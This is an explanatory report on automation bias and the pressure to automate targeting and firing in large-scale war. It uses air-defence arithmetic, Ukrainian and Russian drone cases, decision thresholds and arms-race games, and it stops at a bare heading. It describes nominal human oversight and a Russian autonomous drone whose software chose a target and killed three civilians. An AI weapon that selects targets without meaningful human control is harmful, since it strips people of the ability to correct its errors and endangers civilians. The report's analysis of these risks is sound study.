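# Automation bias and the pressure to automate more in large-scale war

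## What is automation bias, and what does it mean to shift to higher automation?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is older than artificial intelligence and also occurs outside the military. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case at the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence of errors, the people who used the system accepted its output and more readily believed that hundreds of local postmasters were stealing.

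Armed forces have dealt with automation bias for decades, mainly because they automated air defence early. In a major war or an acute crisis, commanders are under pressure to let machines do more of the work of detecting targets, choosing them and firing, and the people supervising those machines have less time to notice a mistake. More automation may still be the better choice. It has made flying safer overall, as Kahn and colleagues note, even though over-reliance remains a risk in the cockpit. Whether more automation is better depends largely on how much a person still adds at a given level of automation, and assessing that requires a few precisely defined terms.

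### Large-scale combat and the campaigns before it

The U.S. Army's main manual on how it fights, *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), defines large-scale combat operations as "extensive joint combat operations in terms of scope and size of forces committed", which commanders conduct as a campaign. "Joint" means that several services fight together, and on land the fighting typically involves multiple divisions and corps, formations of many thousands of soldiers. The definition doesn't specify the enemy's strength, but the Army trains first for combat against a "peer threat", and this report uses the term in that narrower sense, to mean sustained fighting between large forces of comparable strength. Such an enemy links networks of sensors to massed long-range fire, keeps ground forces under constant observation, partly with drones, and can inflict heavy casualties quickly. The Army revised the manual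 in March 2025, and the passages that Maxwell (2025) reproduces in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)* still describe large-scale combat as the most lethal form of conventional war.

Counter-insurgency, the fight against armed groups that live among a population, differs from large-scale combat. TRADOC G-2's *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024), an assessment by the intelligence staff of the Army's training command, describes the opponents of two decades of counter-insurgency as extremist organisations with limited objectives and resources and improvised weapons. Large-scale combat is faster and more lethal than those campaigns and uses up fuel and ammunition more quickly, according to the U.S. Army's *Operations Change the Army's Approach to Sustainment*. Many serving officers learned to review proposed strikes against insurgents, and their habits of review probably depend on having the time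 those campaigns often allowed. Irregular fighters often take part in large-scale combat too, so the contrast is one of pace and scale.

A crisis is the period before armed conflict when a threat develops so fast and matters so much that leaders consider committing forces. It can last a long time or turn into war almost at once, and the U.S. Army warns its leaders not to count on a crisis to give them extra time to prepare. The weapon settings a commander chooses during a crisis may therefore still be in use when the first missiles arrive.

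### Four functions, each with its own level

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without a person. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded this on a ten-level scale, with the machine doing more at each level. At level five the machine acts once a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, place the interaction between people and automation at levels two to six.

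A single ladder has an obvious weakness, which is that one system can be highly automated in some respects and hardly at all in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions and gave each its own level. An air-defence battery makes a convenient example. It has a radar, a control station with a few operators, and launchers that carry guided missiles. Its job is to shoot down hostile aircraft and missiles and to leave everything else in the sky alone. The four functions look like this:

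- **Information acquisition.** The radar sweeps the sky and turns echoes into tracks, moving points with a position, speed and course.
- **Information analysis.** Software or an operator labels each track friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence is the track's location, its speed, its electronic emissions and its reply to an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer.
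- **Decision selection.** A person or the software settles which tracks to engage, and in what order.
- **Action implementation.** A launcher fires, and the battery guides the missile to its target.

Even at its most manual setting, this battery's radar and missile guidance are automated. "Manual" describes only the two functions in between, identification and engagement, and often only the decision to fire. Crews of the US Army's Patriot system, which the example draws on, can set each of these two functions to manual or automatic separately. Anyone who proposes "more automation" for a battery therefore needs to specify which function they mean.

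The choice also changes the work that remains. An operator who used to identify tracks now watches software identify them, which is duller and takes a different skill. Cummings and colleagues list problems at either extreme. With too much automation, operators lose practice and awareness of the situation, the system handles unforeseen events poorly, and people need time to diagnose a failure and take over. With too little, routine work under time pressure overloads operators, their own biases affect their decisions, and results vary from one operator to the next.

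The model is very useful for sorting arrangements but is a weaker guide to what people do within them. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with one of their critics that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The battery shows how operators' behavior can come to differ from the model's description.

### One battery, three arrangements

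Under manual approval, the software identifies and ranks threats, but nothing fires until an operator approves the launch. On a quiet day the operator might have a minute for each track the software labels hostile, long enough to look at its height and course, repeat the identification query and call a neighbouring unit. This operator is "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each action. Cummings and colleagues call this arrangement "management by consent".

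When the commander orders supervised automatic fire, the crew turns a switch and the battery engages any track that meets preset criteria. The operator is now "on the loop", able to stop an engagement but not required to approve it. This is called management by exception. Cummings and colleagues put the time available for a veto on the Patriot system at about 15 seconds. If the operator can neither approve nor stop a launch, the human is "out of the loop".

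Writers do not use these phrases consistently. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the US Navy's flight manual for the F/A-18 fighter, which tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch while monitoring it closely. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than pilots can, and a hand on the stick makes a crash more likely. By the definitions here, a pilot who still has time to take over is on the loop.

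Switching the battery from manual approval to automatic fire also changes its legal and political status. It becomes an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Under manual approval, its software works much like a decision-support system, which advises a person, for example by proposing targets, but does not itself use force. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives two examples of decision-support systems: the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets, and Ukraine's Delta, which consolidates battlefield sensor data. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Kahn interprets as covering both weapons and advisory software.

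In the last arrangement, the system is back in manual approval mode, but drones and missiles arrive in a stream and the operator has two seconds per decision. A person still presses a button for every launch, the log records manual mode, and the crew complies with any rule that requires human approval. But two seconds is too short for a second identification query, let alone a call to the neighbouring unit. The operator has time only to read the software's label on the screen and press the button.

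The switch to automatic fire was a formal shift, in which someone raises the level of automation by changing a mode, an order or a rule. An order that widens the criteria for automatic fire, say from ballistic missiles to aircraft, is also a formal shift, even though nobody touches the switch. The two-second case is an effective shift, in which the level rises without any rule change because the human check has become too brief or too dependent on the machine to matter. Reversion, the return to a lower level of automation, can begin with a new order after a formal shift. An effective shift leaves no setting to change back, and the crew may not know that the level has risen.

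One system can have a higher formal level of automation than another but a lower effective level. An operator with 15 seconds to veto a shot has more time to catch a mistake than an operator with two seconds to approve one, though the rules give the second operator more control. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an overwhelmed crew freezes, a battery that needs manual approval lets attackers through, while a battery on automatic fire shoots at whatever the software has labelled hostile, including mislabelled friendly aircraft.

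A system can in effect shift to higher automation even when its operators are not short of time. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard counterpart to Patriot, can automatically remove tracks from the display if they match preset criteria for clutter such as weather. Operators cannot question a track they never see, however much time they have. The decision remains formally human, but automated analysis has taken over part of it, and a single scale of automation levels would not show this. Poor training can also cause an effective shift. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who wrote that a semi-automatic system run by inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

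### Errors, and the four outcomes of advice

Over-reliance on automation can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an automated system, as when an air-defense battery's software labels a returning friendly jet hostile and the operator fires. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the software doesn't flag a low, slow drone and an operator who could have spotted it on the raw radar display does nothing.

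Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than the task requires. A crew can be complacent for months without harm if the software happens to be right. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the rejection of advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. Calibrated reliance falls between the two and means relying on a system only as far as its actual accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues trace over-reliance not only to the user but also to the design of the system and the organisation around both, and add that workload and stress can make it worse or, sometimes, better.

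Whenever a system gives advice, one of four things happens:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error: the battery fires on a friendly jet | Correct rejection: the operator spares the jet |
| **Advice is right** | Correct use: the battery fires on an attacker | Missed benefit, perhaps from algorithm aversion: the attacker gets through |

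Omission errors fall outside the table, because in those cases the system offered nothing to follow or reject.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use these four outcomes in an experiment with West Point cadets, coding wrong advice followed as automation bias and right advice rejected as algorithm aversion. This coding is valid only where people could have checked the advice themselves, and the study restricts it to those cases. In the field, it is much harder to infer bias or aversion from the outcomes. Suppose the software is right 95 times in 100 and an unaided operator 80 times. If the operator has nothing else to go on, following the software every time is calibrated reliance, yet it still produces five commission errors per hundred labels. Likewise, an operator who rejects a correct label might have rejected the same words from a human colleague, in which case the rejection does not show algorithm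 aversion.

The table also helps identify when a human check no longer affects the outcome. Let *e* be the share of hostile labels that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong labels that the operator rejects, and *r* the share of correct labels that the operator rejects by mistake. Out of all hostile labels, the battery then fires on friendly aircraft in a share *e*(1 − *c*) and lets attackers through in a share (1 − *e*)*r*. In an invented example, five of 100 hostile labels are wrong. An operator with a minute for each label might reject four of the five wrong labels and two of the 95 correct ones, so the battery would fire on one friendly aircraft and let two attackers through. If an operator with two seconds for each label approves everything, the battery fires on all five friendly aircraft and lets no attackers through, the same result as with no operator.

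The careful operator does better only if sparing four friendly aircraft outweighs missing two attackers, and it may well not if the attackers are ballistic missiles aimed at a crowded base. This is the serious case for more automation, and it gets stronger as the software improves, because a smaller *e* leaves fewer mistakes to catch while every needless rejection still does harm.

The value of a check comes from the gap between *c* and *r*. A flustered operator who rejects one label in ten at random has *c* and *r* both equal to 0.1. The log would show about ten rejections per hundred labels, which an inspector could easily mistake for healthy oversight, even though the rejections have no connection with which labels were wrong. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to know what each track really was, and in a war they may find that out late or never.

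## Why do short decision times, jamming and lost troops push armies to automate?

In a large war, missiles can arrive too fast, or too many at a time, for an operator to spend a minute checking each label. Jamming can cut the radio link that carries the operator's orders, and casualties can leave a unit with nobody to give them. These pressures usually occur together, but they have different remedies, several of which leave the choice of target with a person.

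### A time budget for one battery

Suppose a battery's radar picks up a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 28. The interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it, so the crew has about 63 seconds to decide on the slower missile and 8 on the faster one. An operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement can approve six against the slower missiles and none against the faster ones.

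The numbers are invented, but the same sum works for any battery. If *d* is the detection distance, *v* the missile's speed, *f* the interceptor's flight time and *a* the time per approval, one operator can approve (*d*/*v* − *f*)/*a* engagements, rounded down. Now let twelve missiles arrive together, and assume that every interceptor hits and that the launchers hold enough of them. The battery can then engage this many of the twelve:

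| Arrangement | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 10 seconds per approval | 6 | 0 |
| Two operators | 12 | 0 |
| Twelve operators | 12 | 0 |
| One operator, 5 seconds per approval | 12 | 1 |
| One operator, detection at 50 km | 12 | 3 |
| One 10-second approval for the whole salvo | 12 | 0 |
| Automatic fire | 12 | 12 |

In theory, a second operator closes the gap against the slower missiles. In practice, the two have to divide the tracks so that they don't both fire at the same missile, which uses up some of the time they gained. Adding operators doesn't help against the faster missiles, because operators can share a queue but each decision still takes ten seconds, and only eight are available.

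Detecting the missile earlier gives operators time for more approvals. An operator can make one approval if the missile takes at least 30 seconds to arrive, so a radar that detected the faster missile at 27 km would allow one. At 50 km, each operator would have time for three, and four operators could cover the whole salvo. Better radars and faster interceptors therefore make it easier to keep human approval, but they cost money, and an enemy can cancel the gain with a missile that flies faster, or one that flies lower and stays below the radar's horizon for longer.

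The other way to save time is to approve faster. ARI, a US policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, because an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. At five seconds per approval, there would be just enough time to handle the slower salvo. But the table counts only approvals, and a hurried operator may reject fewer wrong labels. ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems from the minimum, which in effect accepts that five seconds per approval is too slow for the 900 m/s case.

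Automatic fire handles both salvos, but it leaves the operator little time to supervise the second. Even if the battery waits until the last possible moment to launch, the operator has eight seconds to check twelve tracks, or about two-thirds of a second each. That may be enough time to stop all firing, but not to pick out one friendly aircraft. The human judgment that still counts is made earlier, when a commander sets the firing criteria and decides when to switch on automatic fire. Armed forces accepted this trade-off long ago for close-in defence, and ARI lists the Phalanx ship-defence gun, Aegis and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

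### Slow drones in large numbers

A propeller-driven attack drone flies at perhaps 50 metres per second and takes more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 km. One operator could approve 48 engagements in that time, so the difficulty is the number of drones rather than their speed. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 Shahed-type drones launched by Russia that month, an average of about 165 a day. It classes 3,065 of them as strike drones and the rest as decoys. If defenders can't tell the two apart, about four in ten of their approvals, and possibly of their interceptors, go to decoys.

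Jet-powered drones now also reduce the spare time. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked on 28 August 2026 with 96 strike drones, 70% of them jet-powered, and seven missile-like drones. If jet-powered drones fly at 150 metres per second, the battery would have time for 14 approvals instead of 48.

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is one response. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, its makers intend it to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. The article's argument is that requiring approval during a saturation attack can lead to more military and civilian deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. The time available for decisions supports this argument when the attacking drones are tightly bunched or jet-powered, but less so when a dozen propeller drones arrive over several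 minutes. The article includes no casualty figures for either case.

Attackers face a similar problem. According to the same article, the Avengers platform, which feeds Ukraine's Delta system, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which is about one every 50 seconds. More staff would help here, because analysts don't have to decide about a parked vehicle within eight seconds. Without more staff, exhausted analysts may approve identifications they have no time to re-examine, which the article says has already happened in Gaza.

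### Jamming and the last 500 metres

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. Its radio link carries video one way and commands the other, and jammers disrupt it with noise. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before the drone hits anything, according to the news agency УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператром*. ARI regards severed communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a weapon that depends on a link stops working without one, but adds that nobody can call an autonomous weapon back once the link is lost.

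Ukraine's main answer is a function called target lock. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (NPR, 2026) describes a pilot near Kyiv demonstrating it on a drone made by The Fourth Law. He flew towards a moving car and selected it on his monitor. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone steered itself to the car. On this model, the software takes over for the last 500 metres. A person still identifies the target and decides to attack it, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system, though it completes the attack by itself.

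Terminal guidance of this kind raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One or two drones then do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in reporting large gains. But The Fourth Law's module costs only $50 to $100, so it is worth fitting even if the true gain is half as big. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and produced about two million drones in all. According to Trench Art, an independent newsletter on the war, large-scale use began on short-range drones in 2025 and on mid-range drones in 2026.

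Companies and officials often say that a human selects the target, which can mean two different things. A pilot may recognise a tank and mark it, or the software may find something first and the pilot may accept it. *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Мартищенко, Radio Svoboda, October 2026) quotes a soldier praising software that detects a target from a kilometre away and frames it with a square when the pilot may not see it at all. A pilot who accepts that square has formally selected the target but relied on the software to identify it. Identification can in effect shift to the software this way even when the pilot has plenty of time.

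The farther a drone flies after the last human decision, the more time the scene has to change. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, and the scene will usually look much the same at impact as when the pilot chose the target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone that has to fly 200 km on its own could threaten friendly forces or civilians if it makes an error on the way. At 150 km an hour, that flight lasts 80 minutes, long enough for an army truck to drive off and a bus to park in its place.

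Armies can also resist jamming without automating. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. Russia has responded to Ukrainian jamming partly by automating navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that compare the ground below with stored pictures and so depend less on satellite signals. Automating navigation in this way doesn't require any change in how targets are chosen.

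### Losses among the people who fly

Drone operators have become targets. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief, which attributes much of the damage since 2024 to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. One brigade's worst week doesn't show the average loss rate, but the wider shortage of troops is serious. The article reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60% of authorised strength, with some at 30%, and that wounded soldiers wait one to three days for evacuation. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, he gave official figures of 200,000 soldiers absent without leave and two million men evading mobilisation.

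Fedorov's near-term aim was to let operators work from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate aim was full drone autonomy. Long-distance operation already exists for some weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* describes a crew that assembles car-sized Zozulia attack drones, launches them from a catapult and takes shelter, while pilots elsewhere in Ukraine fly them over satellite internet. In late 2025, remotely controlled armed robots held front-line positions for 45 days and were reloaded every 48 hours. President Zelensky claims that ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. In all these cases, soldiers moved out of danger without handing any decisions to a machine.

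Remote control still needs a pilot for each machine, so it saves lives but not much labour. It also makes the link between pilot and machine more important. Zhluktenko says that the Hornet, a mid-range drone that operators control through a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite in a steep dive. A fibre-optic cable defeats jamming, but its limited length keeps the controlling station within reach of the front. Each of these remedies eases one pressure, either jamming or lost troops, but makes the other worse. Software that flies the last stretch eases both and needs less skill from the pilot, which is probably why it has spread so quickly even though alternatives exist.

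### What is in use and what is planned

Official statements about autonomy in Ukraine need careful reading. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the country has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. CSIS found AI doing separate jobs such as target recognition and navigation, but not full autonomy. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise describes military AI there as mainly human-in-the-loop, and Zhluktenko says every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a considerable degree.

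Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes more autonomy, with Hornet drones that "autonomously hunt" supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. Zhluktenko, however, gives the Hornet as an example of a drone that locks onto targets under an operator's control. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software searches for trucks and a person confirms the target, but the published accounts don't make clear whether it works this way.

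Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts the boldest Ukrainian claim, that in a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar ten drones cut their links, searched an area and attacked Russian soldiers with no human part in the final decision. The evidence is thin. The claim rests on one drone developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, and InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that people inferred the result from a later drone flight that found a "couple" of bodies. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. It officially says that it fields no weapon that selects and engages targets by itself and, according to Small Wars Journal, that it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's praise for a drone that it says identifies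 the target and guides itself to impact.

The evidence is stronger for Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, because captured examples lack the parts an operator would need to control them. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, citing the New York Times, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and that its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, then chose a target. The drone failed to get round a building. Ukrainian officials are an interested party, but researchers also examined the code on the drone's computer, which listed the kinds of object to attack. Kateryna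 Bondar of CSIS had said in an earlier interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was far from deployment. She now calls the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous system killing civilians.

Fedorov's newest project, the "Army of Robots", is still a plan. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that he launched it in September 2026, two months after Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister. Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to take a position without infantry within twelve. Zelensky had already announced that drones and ground robots alone had captured a position, but soldiers still have to occupy the ground afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches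 ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*.

### Are people the bottleneck?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that enemy systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He sells autonomous drones, and he is comparing a single computation with what looks like an entire chain of command. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues more carefully that software can cut the time for gathering and sorting information to almost nothing, after which the pace depends on the person deciding. The article limits this claim to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines the outcome. Its first example is cyber defence, where an attacker may exploit a flaw while a repair waits for human review.

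Other steps in an attack often take longer than the human decision. An attack also needs data, an available weapon and time to reach the target. A drone strike at 100 km might take ten minutes of preparation, 40 minutes of flight at 150 km an hour and two minutes for a person to confirm the target. Removing the confirmation would shorten the operation by about 4%. Analysts who use Avengers still have to ration scarce munitions, and listing targets faster doesn't produce more munitions. The first Cipher Brief article says that cheap drones and automatic identification have cut the time from detection to strike from days to minutes. Since people still approve most strikes, much of that saving must have come from steps other than the final decision.

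The reply holds for fixed targets, long flights and supply runs, but not for the 900 m/s missile. There, approval takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 20, so the decision is only a third of the total, but that delay is enough to make the battery fire too late. The decision has to fit into the time left after everything else. The reply also fails when the link is cut, because even a quick decision can't reach the weapon. In that case, a person has to choose the target before the link is lost.

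Moving targets fall somewhere between. A truck at 60 km an hour travels two kilometres during a two-minute confirmation, and a drone that is already overhead can lose the truck while it waits. But if the link is working, a pilot who is watching the truck may need only seconds to confirm the target.

A shortage of people strengthens the bottleneck claim, but mostly for work other than judgment. A pilot who flies each of those 40-minute missions by hand completes one and a half an hour. If software did the flying and the pilot spent two minutes confirming each target, the limit would be 30 an hour, provided the targets came up one after another. On these numbers, automating the flying would let each operator handle 20 times as many missions before the choice of target became the limit.

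## What do fear of destruction and fear of a faster enemy add?

A commander who believes that defeat would destroy the state will accept a weapon whose mistakes would rule it out in a smaller war. Fear of an enemy with faster machines has a similar effect, because it makes waiting for a person look like a way to lose. Both fears can support a rational case for delegating more, but the usual argument leaves out the chance that a machine's mistake will cause the disaster the commander fears.

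### How much error survival seems to justify

Suppose that letting a battery fire automatically raises the chance of surviving an attack by *s*, but adds a probability *p* of one wrongful engagement, such as shooting down an airliner. If survival has value *V* and the error does harm *C*, the expected gain is *sV* and the expected loss is *pC*. Automatic firing then seems acceptable as long as *p* is below *sV*/*C*.

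If *s* = 0.05 and survival matters twice as much as avoiding the error, the threshold is 0.10, so the commander accepts up to one extra chance in ten of shooting down an airliner. If survival matters 20 times as much, the threshold is 1.0, and the commander would accept a battery that was certain to make the mistake. Above that ratio, no test result could give the commander a reason to reject the battery. Most governments would value national survival at far more than 20 airliners, so this case is ordinary.

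The flaw is that *C* treats the error as a loss that goes no further. A battery that shoots down a rival's patrol aircraft during a crisis may start the war it was there to survive. Let *q* be the probability that an error brings on the catastrophe. An error then costs *C* + *qV*, and the threshold becomes *sV*/(*C* + *qV*). However large *V* is, this can never exceed *s*/*q*, because higher stakes raise the cost of the error along with the value of surviving. With *s* at 0.05, the acceptable added error is:

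| *V*/*C* | If errors never spread (*q* = 0) | If one in five does (*q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1.0 (any error) | 0.20 |
| 200 | Any error | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | Any error | 0.25 |

So once the stakes are high, saying that they are even higher adds almost nothing to the argument. The conclusion depends on how *s* compares with *q*, and fear can distort both.

The gain *s* is the chance of an attack multiplied by how much delegation would help if one came. If the chance of attack is one in ten and delegation improves the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, *s* is 0.05. If the real chance of attack is one in fifty, *s* is only 0.01 and the ceiling falls from 0.25 to 0.05. A frightened leader could easily overestimate the chance of attack by that much.

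The value of *q* depends on the weapon and the moment. In the middle of a major war, a battery that hits one of its own side's jets is unlikely to make the war much bigger, so *q* is close to zero and the simple threshold is roughly right. That is a strong argument for automatic air defence under heavy attack. In a crisis, with a rival watching for the first shot, *q* is higher. For a nuclear missile launched on a false alarm, *q* is probably close to 1, and the ceiling falls to *s*. So the same leader could be right to automate the battery but not the missile force.

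The error probability *p* counts only errors that people would not have made anyway. As Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), tired, angry or badly trained people make lethal mistakes too. If software makes fewer, *p* is negative and there is no trade-off. But a commander can act only on an estimate of *p*. Horowitz expects automation bias to be most dangerous early in a technology's life, when people expect more of it than it can do and underestimate its errors. Later, he argues, a "trust gap" can open, and armies refuse technology that works. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although repeating rifles were already mature.

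### Supreme emergency

The philosopher Michael Walzer gave this reasoning its best-known moral form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill and used it for a danger that is imminent and of the worst kind, such as conquest by Nazi Germany. He argued that a political community in that position may override even the rule against deliberately attacking civilians if nothing else will save it. He thought the early British bombing of German cities might have met this test, but that the later bombing did not, because Britain had other ways to fight by then.

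Walzer's conditions are stricter than the simple threshold because they require not only a large *V* but also that the danger be close and the forbidden act be a last resort. The philosopher Tony Coady objected that the exemption favours states over other threatened groups, and that leaders will claim it far more often than the facts warrant. The second objection applies directly to weapons, since a leader who wrongly sees an emergency is overestimating *s*.

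The comparison is limited because Walzer was writing about intended killing. A commander whose automatic battery shoots down an airliner foresaw that risk but did not want it to happen. The decision to delegate is therefore easier to excuse than the bombing of a city, but it may still be unwise if the machine itself could cause the emergency.

### Two sides, each afraid of being slower

A rival's choices affect the sums as well. Suppose that two states each decide whether to automate or hold back, and give each outcome a score for one of them, where higher is better. The scores are invented, and the other state faces the same ones. Two versions of the game lead to very different advice:

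| Outcome | Automating always pays | Holding back pays if the rival does too |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only this state automates | 4 | 3 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival automates | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, a state scores one point more by automating, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore automate and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance would not help, because a state that knows its rival will hold back still scores a point more by automating. Only a penalty, or some other change in the scores, would help.

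The second version is an assurance game. Each state likes mutual restraint best and automates only because it fears being the one that didn't. If the state puts the chance that its rival holds back at *x*, holding back is worth 4*x* + (1 − *x*) and automating is worth 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), so holding back is better when *x* is above one half. If the state comes to believe that the slower side would be wiped out, the score for that outcome drops from 1 to −3, and holding back is better only when *x* is above five-sixths, or about 83%. The state still prefers mutual restraint, but moderate doubt about the rival is now enough to make it automate.

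Different weapons probably belong to different versions. A battery facing missiles at 900 metres per second needs automatic fire whether or not a person launched them, so a rival's promise about its own software would not remove that need. Nuclear launch looks more like the assurance game. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and that leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, which gives them reasons to hold back if they feel safe enough. Conventional attack is harder to place. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's view that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker defeat. The prospect of victory pushes states towards the first version, while fear of defeat pushes them towards the second.

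States also struggle to assure each other about how much they have automated. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. A rival could change a mode setting overnight. If its automation had increased in practice without an official change, the rival itself might not know how automated its forces were.

Horowitz favours modest confidence-building measures. One is a promise to keep a person in nuclear launch decisions, a principle Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024. Another is an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Such an agreement wouldn't prevent machine errors, but it might make the other side more willing to believe that an incident was an error,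 which would lower *q*.

### Speed and the second strike

Horowitz had already written about speed in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes a talk on the same research, he used military history to examine how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, the stability of deterrence and escalation during a war. In his 2026 article, he argues that if conventional war speeds up, leaders may fear losing too fast to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land) or pre-delegation (authorising commanders in advance to fire). Automating conventional weapons could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if nobody automated a nuclear weapon.

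Horowitz argues that how far a state automates depends mainly on its confidence in its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The more confident it is, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. Both models above give the same result. A state that can retaliate anyway gains little safety from a machine, so *s* is small. It also has less to fear from being the slower side, so it needs less assurance before it holds back. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States, which chose not to develop an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber.

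AI could also weaken that confidence. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts this would make a disarming attack possible. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass on their positions and strike before they moved. Monitoring the seas would take vast numbers of sensors with better batteries than exist now. Still, a government that believes its forces can be tracked may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

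Horowitz gives weight to the opposing argument that a faster conventional defeat need not undermine deterrence, because nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat. The danger is greater, though, where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks. Software that recognises a launch sooner could also give leaders more time to think. He concedes that there isn't yet evidence to decide between the two sides, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage.

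His prediction will be hard to test because some governments have a second reason to automate. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and a machine can't refuse an order or join a coup. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, which Horowitz links to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior. But Russia is also an autocracy, so we can't tell from this example which of the two fears matters more.

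### Perimeter

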